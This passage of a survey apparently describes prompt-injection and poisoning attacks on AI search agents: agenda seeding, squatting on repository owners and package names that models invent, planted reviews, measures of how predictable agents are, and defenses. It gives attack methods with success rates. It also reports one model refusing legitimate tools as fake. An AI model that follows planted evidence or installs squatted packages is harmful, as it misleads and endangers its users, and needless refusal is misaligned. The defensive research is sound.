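| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 0.489 |
| Retrieving more documents | 23.9% | 0.506 |
| Root-query anchoring | 18.3% | 0.617 |

Quality probably rose because the reports stayed closer to what the user had asked, which the grading method rewards. Anchoring also lowered the score in two other open-source systems, from 7.5 to 4.0 percent in Perplexica and from 15.9 to 6.6 percent in DeerFlow. However, these averages come from only ten questions, and in both systems the scores varied between questions by about as much as the averages themselves. The planted documents also remain in the search results, and Pan and colleagues expect that an attacker could get past anchoring by wording those documents to match the original question.

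### Planting a criterion that stays on topic

Luo and colleagues published a harder test in November 2026. In the 3,520 sandbox runs mentioned earlier, their simulated attacker tried to change what the agent compared, which they call agenda seeding.

The researchers invented five products in each of 20 categories, such as portable power stations and robot vacuums. One product led on three of four ordinary buying criteria, and the attacker promoted the one that ranked third. The attacker had three pages on three domains. The first was a buying guide that agreed with the other reviews but added that most of them overlook a performance measure that the researchers had made up. It did not mention the attacker's product. The other two pages covered the measure and reported that the attacker's product scored far above the rest.

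The agent ran three rounds of searches and then named a top pick. Without an attack, all three models chose the best product every time. With agenda seeding, the attacker's product came first in these shares of runs:

| Genuine pages in the category | Qwen3.8-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 22.5% | 2.5% | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 47.5% | 7.5% | 30.0% | 28.0% |

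Three pages that only praised the product did much worse. With these pages, the agents put the product first in none of the runs with 18 genuine pages and in 6 percent of the runs with six. Adding an instruction to AI systems changed these figures to 5 and 1 percent, respectively. The agents read the three pages in every run, but the other reviews contradicted them. No genuine page contradicted the claim that the invented measure mattered, because none mentioned the measure.

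The agent searched for the invented measure by name in 72 percent of runs with 18 genuine pages and 88 percent of runs with six. The attacker had supplied the agent's next query and had already prepared a page to match it. This step helped the attack but was not essential, because in the smaller collection ordinary first-round queries had already returned the pages about the measure in 82 percent of runs.

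DeepSeek's model mentioned the measure in every report and still seldom let it decide the ranking. A defender could try to enforce that separation by having the user fix the criteria before the search begins, which was not among the four defenses that Luo and colleagues tested. Their results for Qwen and DeepSeek combined, with 160 runs behind each figure, were:

| Defense | Attacker's product first | Best product first | Best product first, no attack | Attacker's product first, two guides |
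|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 18.8% |
| Detecting instructions | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | not tested |
| Anchoring queries | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% | not tested |
| Asking the model to verify | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Tagging provenance | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% | 17.5% |

Instruction detection stopped only the pages that contained instructions, and it increased the amount of text the models processed by about 69 percent.

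Luo and colleagues tested a different anchoring defense from the one in FORGE. They dropped the follow-up queries least similar in meaning to the user's question, whereas Pan and colleagues put the question back into the prompt. The experiment therefore does not show that FORGE's version fails. Both versions probably share a problem, though, because an invented performance measure for power stations is still relevant to someone choosing a power station. The similarity filter removed only 39 percent of queries that named the invented measure, and it also removed 9 percent of follow-up queries in runs without an attack.

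The verification prompt told the model to cross-check its sources and distrust measures that only a few of them mentioned. It cut the attack's success rate by more than half, and on Kimi-K3 from 30 percent to zero in 20 runs. But the agents also answered less often, giving no top pick in 22.5 percent of attacked runs and 12.5 percent of runs without an attack. Users therefore received the right recommendation less often with this defense than without it, even under attack.

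Provenance tagging, the researchers' own proposal, checks whether a follow-up query depends on a term that only one website has used so far. If it does, the agent labels what it finds through that query and must not let those findings decide its conclusion. Tagging did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack, but it triggered in only 21 percent of attacked runs. The last column gives the results when the attacker replaced one of the pages about the measure with a second buying guide on another domain. Tagging had almost no effect once two sites used the term. The second guide was designed to defeat tagging, so the low figure for the verification prompt in that column is little evidence of how the prompt would perform against an attacker who targets verification.

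The experiment used a few hundred generated pages, a simple keyword search that returned four results at a time, and models with reasoning mode switched off. Luo and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the attack is feasible and do not offer its percentages as estimates for commercial products.

### Repository owners that models make up

Agents also need exact names to fetch software, and models often fill in missing parts themselves. A project's address on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, combines the owner's name and the project's name, but users tend to remember only the project's. If a user asks a coding agent to download a project without naming its owner, the model has to supply the owner's name. If it invents one that nobody has registered, an attacker can register that name and wait for agents to download from it.

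Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call this HalluSquatting. They gave six models the names of 15 projects and asked each model 100 times per project for the download command. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1 and 5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Their answers were wrong 92.4 percent of the time for ten popular projects created in 2025, compared with 0.9 percent for five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018. The researchers attribute the gap to training data, which probably included the old addresses many times and the new ones never.

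The errors were also repetitive. Six models and ten recent projects make 60 pairs, each with 100 answers. A single name accounted for more than half of the answers in 26 pairs, and for at least 90 percent in 12 of those. (The dominant name may have been correct in up to four of the 26.) Another pair produced 91 different names. A later section measures this concentration with min-entropy, which depends on the attacker's single best guess.

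Different models often made the same mistake. For another project, which the researchers studied in detail, five of the six models gave the same invented address most often, in 76 to 87 percent of their answers. Many wrong names followed simple patterns that an outsider could work out from the project's name without querying a model. Across the ten recent projects, 27 percent of all answers contained an owner name that was available to register.

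The researchers registered one such address, put a harmless copy of the real project there, and made changes only on their own test machines. Six coding assistants, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, each fetched the copy in 7 to 20 of 20 trials. The full attack, in which the assistant also acted on the altered files, succeeded in 20 to 65 percent of trials, depending on the product and the type of attack.

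### Searching before fetching

Searching the web for the project first prevented most of these errors. Spira and colleagues ran Cursor's command-line agent with three models, five recent projects and several wordings of the request, and obtained 1,381 usable addresses. Of these, 93.4 percent were correct when the agent had searched the web first (877 of 939), compared with 0.9 percent when it had not (4 of 442).

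The agent decided when to search, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap is too large for such differences to explain much of it. Another test on ten projects found the same pattern within a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was always right when it searched and always wrong when it did not. However, for one project that shared its name with something else, Gemini 3 Flash gave a wrong address in 39 to 55 percent of runs even though it searched every time.

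Whether an agent searches depends on the model and on small changes in wording. When the user wrote "clone" and the project's name, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99 percent of runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 21 percent. When the user asked the agent to print the command, Gemini searched in 2 percent of runs and Sonnet in 49 percent. Because no wording was safe for every model, the researchers recommend building the search into the tool that fetches the software, so that the model cannot skip it.

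Personal assistants that install add-ons, known as skills, make a related mistake. In one marketplace, a skill's displayed title can differ from the identifier needed to install it, and assistants tend to derive the identifier from the title or drop a word. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 127 of 140 requests for 14 skills led to an unregistered identifier. The researchers chose skills whose names make this error likely, so the rate for an average skill is probably lower.

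The companies disagreed about who is responsible for the problem. GitHub replied that anyone may register an available name and that the risk comes from the agents. Cursor and Anthropic ruled the report outside the scope of their bug-bounty programs, while Google passed it to a product team. ClawHub, the skill marketplace, said it screens what people publish and was considering reserving high-risk names and requiring a search before installation. Until the platforms act, whoever runs the agent has to make sure it searches before installing.

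### Software packages that do not exist

Programs also depend on packages, ready-made components that developers install by name from public registries. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register those names too. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated a large study of models from 2023 and 2024, putting the same programming questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models produced 199,840 answers without access to search, and Churilov checked each suspicious package name against PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript.

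Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names the models mentioned did not exist. The earlier study had found averages of 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones, so the open model in the new group had caught up with the commercial ones, while the best commercial rate had hardly changed. These rates are far below the 92 percent for recent GitHub projects because most programming questions call for well-known packages, whereas Spira and colleagues asked for new projects and left out half of the address.

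All five models invented the same 104 package names, which made up under 5 percent of the 2,282 different invented names but about 42 percent of all mentions of invented names. An earlier count of 127 included names that were correct in context. An attacker who registered one of the 104 could reach users of four companies' models, though four of the names belong to a namespace that outsiders cannot use and PyPI's rules block some of the others. More than half of the 104 differ by one character from a real package's name.

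Checking that a package exists does not protect an agent once an attacker has registered the name. The agent has to confirm that the package is the one the task calls for, or install only from an approved list. Churilov found at least 23 names that the models still suggested after the registries had removed malware published under them.

Few people seem to be registering invented names so far. About 1 percent of the 2,282 names had been registered within roughly six months, at least one of them with malware. Churilov could also test whether publicity makes registration more likely, because the list of names shared by all five models had accidentally been public since April 2026. One of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, which is about the same rate. With so few published names, the comparison could have detected only a rise to about 10 percent or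 more.

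## Measuring how predictable an agent is

The attacks described so far succeeded when an agent kept returning to the same page, sub-question or invented name. An operator can measure how often its own agent does this by running it many times on realistic questions and recording everything it consults.

### Running the measurement

1. Choose the questions. Take them from the agent's real traffic where possible, sort them by topic and write several paraphrases of each. Invented questions can make an agent look more predictable than it is. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times for each of two countries. Answers to the prompts they had written themselves varied less between runs than answers to prompts from existing datasets, one of which consists of real chatbot conversations.
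2. Repeat each question at least twice in quick succession on each of several days, using the product, version and settings that users get. The route matters. When Amani and colleagues sent their test prompts to an OpenAI model through its programming interface, ten domains supplied 48 percent of search results, more than twice the share in people's own ChatGPT conversations.
3. Log every search query, every address returned or opened, and every package or repository name, with the order and time. The sources a product displays are a poor substitute. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, compared two lists captured from ChatGPT's consumer interface. Of 604 addresses credited in the answers, only 5 were among the 1,481 in the exposed search results.
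4. Mark what an outsider could write to or take over. This includes forum threads, wikis, customer reviews, expired domains and names that nobody has registered. A locked thread that accepts no more comments does not count.
5. Calculate the measures below for each topic. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, STORM had 48 recurring editable pages on canceling Xfinity and one on weight-loss supplements, so an average over both would describe neither.

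One question cannot represent its whole topic. In the *Ask Again* data, differences between individual prompts accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in answer stability, while topic, product and country together accounted for less than 5 percent. An operator with a fixed budget will usually learn more from adding questions than from repeating a few of them hundreds of times.

### Recurrence, coverage and min-entropy

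Recurrence is the share of related questions for which the agent retrieves a given page. Zhang and colleagues calculated it from one run per question. With repeated runs, the formula becomes an average:

recurrence of page *u* = (1/|*Q*|) × Σ *p*(*u* | *q*)

Here *Q* is the set of related questions, |*Q*| is the number of questions in it, and *p*(*u* | *q*) is the share of runs on question *q* that retrieve page *u*. If a page appears in 80 percent of runs on one question, 40 percent on another and none on a third, its recurrence is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0) / 3 = 0.4.

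An attacker can also plant material on several pages. Coverage is the share of runs that touch at least one of the attacker's best *m* writable sources:

coverage(*m*) = max over *S* of (runs that retrieve at least one source in *S*) / (all runs)

where *S* can be any set of *m* writable sources. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent retrieves a forum thread 60 times, a video page 50 times and a wiki article 30 times. If 45 of the video's runs also include the thread, the two together cover only 65 runs. If only 5 of the wiki article's runs include the thread, those two cover 85. The attacker's best pair is therefore the thread and the less popular wiki article, and coverage rises from 60 percent with one page to 85 percent with two.

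Checking every possible set takes too long when *m* is large. A standard shortcut is to pick the source that covers the most runs, then the one that covers the most of the remaining runs, and so on. This always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage. The operator should pick the sources using half the runs and calculate coverage on the other half, because the top pages in any sample rank highly partly by chance. Coverage is an upper limit on exposure, since a system may retrieve a page but cut the planted text. In the WARP tests, exposure was 57 to 76 percent for single pages.

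Min-entropy applies when the agent makes a single choice, such as which database to query first or which repository owner to name. It depends only on the probability of the most likely option, *p*max:

min-entropy = −log₂(*p*max)

An agent that picks its most likely source 90 percent of the time has 0.15 bits, one that does so 50 percent of the time has 1 bit, and one that picks among twelve equally likely sources has 3.6 bits. Each additional bit halves the chance that the attacker's best guess is right. For the invented repository owners in the previous section, 12 of the 60 combinations of model and project had at most 0.15 bits.

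The more familiar Shannon entropy averages over all the options, which can make an agent look less predictable than it is. Suppose an agent starts with one site half the time and otherwise picks evenly from a thousand others. Its Shannon entropy is about 6 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who prepares the most likely site succeeds in half the runs.

The probabilities also have to reflect what the attacker knows. Suppose an agent handles twelve topics equally often and always starts with the same site for a given topic, with a different site for each topic. Its first choice has 3.6 bits of min-entropy when pooled over all runs, but zero bits for an attacker who cares about only one topic.

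### How many runs are enough

If an agent retrieves a page in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of missing it in *k* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with never seeing the page, at 95 percent confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

With no sightings in 100 runs, the upper limit on the rate is just under 3 percent. The limit is 26 percent for ten runs and 63 percent for three, so a small test rules out very little. For larger samples, the limit is about 3/*k*, where *k* is the number of runs, so an operator who wants to rule out rates above 1 percent needs about 300 runs without a sighting.

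An attacker needs far fewer runs than a defender, who has to show that no page is worth targeting. The attacker has to find only one such page, and a page that comes up half the time has a 99.9 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten trial runs.

The formula assumes independent runs. If the product stores an answer and serves it again, 100 runs may amount to one. Runs on the same day also share that day's news, search index and software version. Mehri and colleagues simulated changes in sources between days and calculated 95 percent confidence intervals that allowed for chance in the selection of questions but not of days. These intervals contained the true value in 76 percent of simulations with 25 questions, but in only 16 percent with 1,600, because the extra questions narrowed the intervals without removing the error from the selection of days. Operators should therefore resample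 days as well as questions when they calculate margins of error.

Small samples also make min-entropy estimates too low. In 24 draws from twelve equally likely sources, the most frequent source usually comes up four or five times instead of twice, which gives an estimate of about 2.3 to 2.6 bits instead of the true 3.6. This makes the agent look more predictable than it is, which is a safer error than the reverse.

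Identifying which source is the favorite is harder. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues studied the similar problem of identifying the item that answers most often list first. Eight runs almost always identified it when it led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it about half the time and 25 runs did so 60 percent of the time. A near tie hardly affects min-entropy, but an operator deciding which pages to watch should include both sources.

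### Different words, same pages

An agent can vary its queries a great deal and still use the same sources, or repeat a query and use different ones. In the *Ask Again* study, ChatGPT (mostly GPT-5.5) used the same search query in every run for only 2 of the 400 combinations of prompt and country in July 2026, while Perplexity did so for 298. Even when two ChatGPT runs used the same query, they cited different sets of domains in 64 percent of the pairs compared.

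Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, examined 26,482 research runs by Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open-weight agent. The agent kept rewording its queries, but from the eighth search onward only 39 percent of results were new. Its searches also returned 55 percent of the documents it had already opened, usually among the top three results. These repeats occurred within single runs, so they do not measure how often separate runs reach the same page, but they do show that rewording a query may turn up few new documents.

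When an agent changes its approach, both its wording and its sources can change. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares successive queries by the fraction of their combined words that they share. An overlap of at least 0.85 counts as a repeat, and one below 0.25 counts as a new angle. Of the six agents compared, Kimi K2.6 tried new angles most often, in 70 percent of its moves, and its searches also returned the largest number of distinct documents, about 60 per question.

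An operator can apply the same word-overlap score to queries from separate runs and report it next to coverage. A change to the agent that lowers this score but leaves coverage at 80 percent does almost nothing to stop an attacker.

### How stable sources are in commercial products

Several studies from 2026 asked commercial products the same question repeatedly and compared the sources. They usually report overlap (shared sources as a fraction of all the sources in either run). Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, used 32 German-language consumer questions from the Swiss market. The average overlaps between runs close together in time were:

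| Product | Schulte and colleagues, March 2026 | Mehri and colleagues, July 2026 | Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Gemini | 0.51 | not tested | 0.38 |
| Perplexity | 0.28 | not tested | 0.85 |
| Google AI Mode | 0.32 | not tested | not tested |

The studies differ on which product is the most stable. They used different questions and rules for what counts as a source, and the products may have changed between March and July. All three were designed to measure how visible brands and websites are in AI answers, and Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells such measurements. The studies are useful preliminary evidence of how much sources vary, but none measured everything the products read, and none can replace a test of the operator's own agent.

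*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), an audit with a different purpose, put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, which answers from Reddit discussions, and asked each one three times about five hours apart. For questions drawn from large communities, 42 percent of pairs of runs used exactly the same posts, and the other pairs had a median overlap of only 0.26. For smaller communities, 25 percent of pairs were identical. The choice of posts is almost perfectly predictable for some questions, which an average would hide.

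Reddit Answers did not depend on a few standard threads across these questions. The most-reused 1 percent of posts appeared in 5.1 percent of answers for the large communities and 3.5 percent for the small ones. The questions covered subjects from tax to parenting, so this is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that pages recur within narrow topics. The low reuse across subjects suggests that an attacker has to choose a topic before looking for a page.

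Overlap is also the wrong measure of what one planted page can achieve. Suppose an agent reads ten pages per run, one always the same and nine always new. The overlap between any two runs is 1/19, or about 0.05, yet the fixed page appears in every run. Even the median of just over 0.01 that Pykälä and Kaski found for Google's research agent is compatible with a page or two being cited in most reports, which recurrence would reveal.

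Sources differ more between products than between runs of a single product. Zhang and colleagues tested three open-source systems that shared a search service and a model, and the overlap between their sets of recurring editable pages was 0.13 to 0.20. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites a study of 11,500 queries in which ordinary Google results, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini had an average overlap below 0.2. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the domains that four older AI products cited with those in Google's top ten for 1,000 questions about the best products and services. The overlap ranged from 4 percent for GPT-4o to 15 percent for Perplexity Sonar Pro. An attacker who studies only Google results may therefore pick the wrong pages, and would do better to query the target product.

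A measurement also goes out of date. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, one study found that only 18 percent of the pages behind AI Overviews were the same after two months, compared with 45 percent for ordinary Google results. Operators should repeat the measurement at least every few months, and after every change of model or search provider.

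### What to assume about the attacker

Predictability depends on who is doing the predicting, so a result means little without a description of the attacker. Luo and colleagues sort attackers by what they can do:

| Level | Capability |
|---|---|
| C0 | No attacker; the agent makes errors such as inventing references |
| C1 | Publish their own pages |
| C2 | Edit existing pages that belong to others, such as forum threads and wikis |
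| C3 | Insert entries into search results, for example through advertising or a compromised search tool |
| C4 | Submit requests to the agent as a user |
| C5 | Observe the agent's queries or network traffic |
| C6 | Control a supplier, such as a search service, crawler or tool server |

Recurrence and coverage matter most at C1 and C2, where attackers have to wait for the agent to come to them. An attacker at C3 can reach the agent without knowing its habits, since the planted entry appears in whatever results the agent requests. At C5, varied wording no longer hides what the agent is looking for, because the attacker sees each query. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed covers C6.

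One recommendation is to state what the attacker knows along with the capability level, since success rates are otherwise not comparable. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) offers a scale for the attacker's knowledge. It considers suspects who plant material on their own devices in case investigators later examine the devices with an AI tool. At K1, the suspect knows only that an investigation might happen. At K2, the suspect knows the type of tool or its role, such as summarizing chat logs. At K3, the suspect knows the product, model, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and workflow.

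The gap between K1 and K3 can be small. A commercial product ships with the same prompts and workflow for every customer, so a suspect who correctly guesses the product can study a copy offline without interacting with any investigation. Breitinger and colleagues note, however, that the suspect needs a matching version, and that a suspect who cannot identify the product needs an attack that works on several products.

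An attacker can also test research agents that anyone can use or subscribe to, by asking the questions that the target's users are likely to ask and noting which sources come up. *Ask Again* collected 60,000 responses in four days through a commercial data service, without logging in to any of the three products. Switching between Germany and the United States changed the answers little on average, so an attacker can often run these tests from another country.

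System prompts are not a dependable secret either. Amani and colleagues used the instructions for three OpenAI models, which outsiders had already reconstructed and published. When they gave o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched the web for 478 of 1,000 prompts instead of 634, still far more than the 140 for GPT-5.3-chat itself. A customer who rewrites the instructions may therefore change the agent's behavior somewhat, but much of that behavior comes from a model that the attacker can also use.

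A cautious operator should assume C2 and K3 for any agent built on a widely sold product. The attacker then lacks only what is private to the deployment, such as the user's exact question, stored memory and internal documents. To test how much keeping this information private protects the agent, the operator can give a colleague a public account and a description of the agent's job, but no access to its logs. The colleague uses the account to try likely questions, then names the ten writable pages that seem most useful to an attacker. The share of logged runs that retrieved at least one of those pages measures how well an outsider can predict what the agent retrieves. Comparing this share with coverage(10), which is calculated from the logs, shows how much less well an attacker predicts without the logs.

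## Defenses that work even when the attacker knows where the agent will look

An agent that always checks a water filter's certification in the certifier's own database is completely predictable, but outsiders gain nothing from knowing this because they cannot write to the database. This is the main argument against relying on unpredictability. Randomization lowers *e*, the share of runs that retrieve planted material, but not *s*, the share of those runs in which the material changes the answer. Reading only sources that attackers cannot alter keeps *e* near zero, and weighing evidence well keeps *s* low. Neither defense requires secrecy, and an agent using either one can follow the same steps every time, which makes it easier to test.

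How far this argument holds depends on how well current models weigh evidence and how many tasks an agent can do without the open web.

### How well models resist planted evidence

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, used a test framework called SearchGEO to measure how well models resist planted search results. They wrote 44 questions asking for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and invented a product or service for the attacker to promote in each case. Thirteen models answered every question once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks, for 308 cases per model. A program served stored Google results and, in the attack cases, replaced the top one or top three of ten with planted ones. The first search in those cases always returned planted material, so the simulated attacker had in effect predicted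 the agent's search perfectly. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the invented product or service, even with caveats.

| Model | All six attacks | One forged authority | Three agreeing sources | Authority plus two pages citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
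| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
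| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The other three attacks rarely worked. Instructions hidden in a page's code succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases on average, false evidence hidden in the same places in 2.4 percent, and a false search snippet above an honest page in 1.2 percent.

The number of distinct sources mattered most. On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39 percent of the time when the planted results appeared to come from one source, 55 percent with two, and 77 percent with three. Showing the model two or three copies of the same institutional page made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the planted results in the list.

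The two most resistant models seem to resist the attack in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted results might be coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training. Searching more did not by itself protect a model. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches and still recommended the product in 9.1 percent of attacked cases.

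No attack succeeded in the 264 cases tested. By the formula in the previous section, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.1 percent, or higher because the cases share only 44 questions. In eight cases, the attack moved Claude's answer noticeably toward the attacker's claim, though Claude did not recommend the product.

### What resistance costs

The same researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source personal assistant, in ten high-stakes tasks such as payroll. With clean search results, Claude gave no useful answer for any task, and in eight it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. When three planted sources promoted an invented add-on, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and printed the installation command. So GPT-5.4-mini's near-perfect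 score on ordinary products did not extend to software it knew less about.

Claude's false rejections may be specific to OpenClaw, since it made none in 11 clean tests with other tools. An operator should still test a cautious model on legitimate but unfamiliar products, because a model can have a low attack success rate and still refuse many of these products.

A prompt can make a weaker model more careful. Chen and colleagues told three models to rank sources by quality, watch for planted instructions, and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The attack success rate fell from 17.4 to 6.1 percent on MiniMax M2.7, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 31.4 to 24.6 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. However, asking for three sources does little against an attacker who supplies all of them. On Gemini, the attack with an authority and two pages citing it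 succeeded slightly more often with the prompt (68.2 percent) than without it (65.9 percent).

### Newer models

In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker and planted reviews of it online, and several chatbots then recommended it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against this kind of attack. Ten models, most of them newer than those in SearchGEO, answered 120 shopping questions by searching 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones. The researchers kept each false claim the same and made its presentation more convincing in three stages. The table gives the share of exposed runs in which the agent spoke well of the invented brand, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that warned about planted evidence.

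| Model | Bare claim | Claim inside a guide or review | Claim with reports, ratings and certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but these results still show that a zero in one test proves little about another. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet it endorsed invented brands in 30 to 52 percent of exposed runs with the ordinary prompt. The two studies used different products and planted pages, and Bi and colleagues counted even a remark that a brand was "worth considering" as an endorsement, so the gap doesn't mean Anthropic's models became easier to fool.

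With the warning, the share of exposed runs in which the agent looked for and found independent evidence about the brand rose from about 2 to 17 percent across all ten models. That share was 17 percent in all three stages, but endorsements rose from 28.6 percent for a bare claim to 38.6 percent for the best-supported one. The warning also added 1.8 searches or page visits per question and about 25 percent more text to process, and answers became slightly less useful on every model. In the two models tested with and without reasoning mode, turning it on lowered endorsements by 9 to 20 percentage points.

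Careful reading greatly reduces the risk for some models, but it may not be enough. The remaining defenses limit what the agent reads or how much any one source can affect its answer.

### Approved sources

A fixed list of approved sources keeps out new websites, edited forum threads and pages that fill a data void. Unlike a list of blocked sites, it excludes everything that nobody has vetted. The software that fetches pages should enforce the list, because a model may ignore a rule in its prompt. The software must also remove search snippets from unlisted sites, since planted snippets alone were enough for an attack to succeed in the WARP tests. Some entries should cover only part of a site, because a company's domain may also host its customer forum.

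The list excludes first-hand accounts, small publishers and most recent news. An agent that reads only four testing laboratories cannot learn that last week's antivirus update crashes computers if only users have reported it.

Attackers can also use a short list to choose which sites to break into or bribe. If any one of 20 sites can settle a question, an attacker needs to compromise only the least secure one. Domains can expire and be bought by someone else, as Carlini and colleagues showed for image datasets, so somebody has to review the list regularly.

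Operators need to restrict an agent's search even if they add good sources to it. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of research agents, misleading evidence lowered the accuracy of four otherwise strong agents by 66 to 88 percentage points. The agents often failed to find the underlying records or act on them when a ready-made answer was available. If a regulator's database is the authority on drug approvals, the operator should make its entry decide whether a drug is approved, whatever else the agent has read.

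### Signed and versioned records

A publisher computes a digital signature from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the key's holder and has not changed since it was signed. Versioning works without the publisher's help. The operator reviews a document or software package, stores its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the content does), and has the agent accept only content with that hash.

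Signatures let an agent reject altered copies and impostors, and reading a fixed version protects it from edits made after the review. In the Reddit case described earlier, an agent that used the thread's first version would not have seen the link to the health app. For a wiki, the agent could read the newest version that stayed up for at least a day, similar to the delay Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia's snapshots. Editors may take longer than that to notice an edit to an obscure article.

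Few web pages carry a signature that an agent can check, so requiring one rules out most of the web. Fixed versions go out of date and can miss corrections and security updates.

A valid signature proves who published a record, but the publisher may be wrong or dishonest. An attacker who registers a package name that models tend to invent can sign the malicious package correctly. The operator must therefore decide in advance whose key to trust for each kind of record, and replace the key if someone steals it. Pinning a record to a reviewed version has a similar weakness, because it preserves any false statement the reviewer missed.

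### Checking that sources are independent

Three pages that repeat one press release are one piece of evidence. An independence check traces each claim to its origin where possible and counts origins instead of pages. Signs of a shared origin include the same owner or author, near-identical wording, publication within a few days of each other, and citations that lead back to the same study.

This check stops copied pages and citation chains. It also makes the agent doubt some true claims, because many facts have only one origin. A manufacturer's recall notice may be the only source for every news story about the recall. The agent therefore needs an exception for sources with direct knowledge, which is in effect a small approved list.

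An attacker can defeat an independence check by making the pages look unrelated. SearchGEO's three-source attack used a report, a forum thread and a news article that backed the same product without citing each other. A domain's age proves little, since the planted pages in the data-void experiment did best on a domain more than six years old. Chen and colleagues recommend independence checks but did not test them. The closest thing to a test is Luo and colleagues' work on provenance tagging, which had almost no effect once two websites used the attacker's invented term. A failed check is still good evidence that sources are connected, but passing does little to show that they are independent.

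Some planted pages contain nothing false. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes sellers who could publish accurate pages for products that closely match a request but fail one of its requirements. Neither a signature nor an independence check would catch such a page, so the agent has to compare the product with each requirement separately.

### Answering from each document separately

Another approach accepts that some documents may be false and limits how much each can do. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed the best-known version, RobustRAG. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents retrieved for the question.) For short answers it works as follows:

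1. The system retrieves a fixed number of passages, such as ten, and separates them into groups, often with one passage in each.
2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer does not raise its count.
4. It discards keywords below a threshold, and the model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

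Because each group here holds one passage, a single planted passage can change only one of the ten answers and add only one to any keyword's count. If all ten passages went into one prompt, it could change the whole answer.

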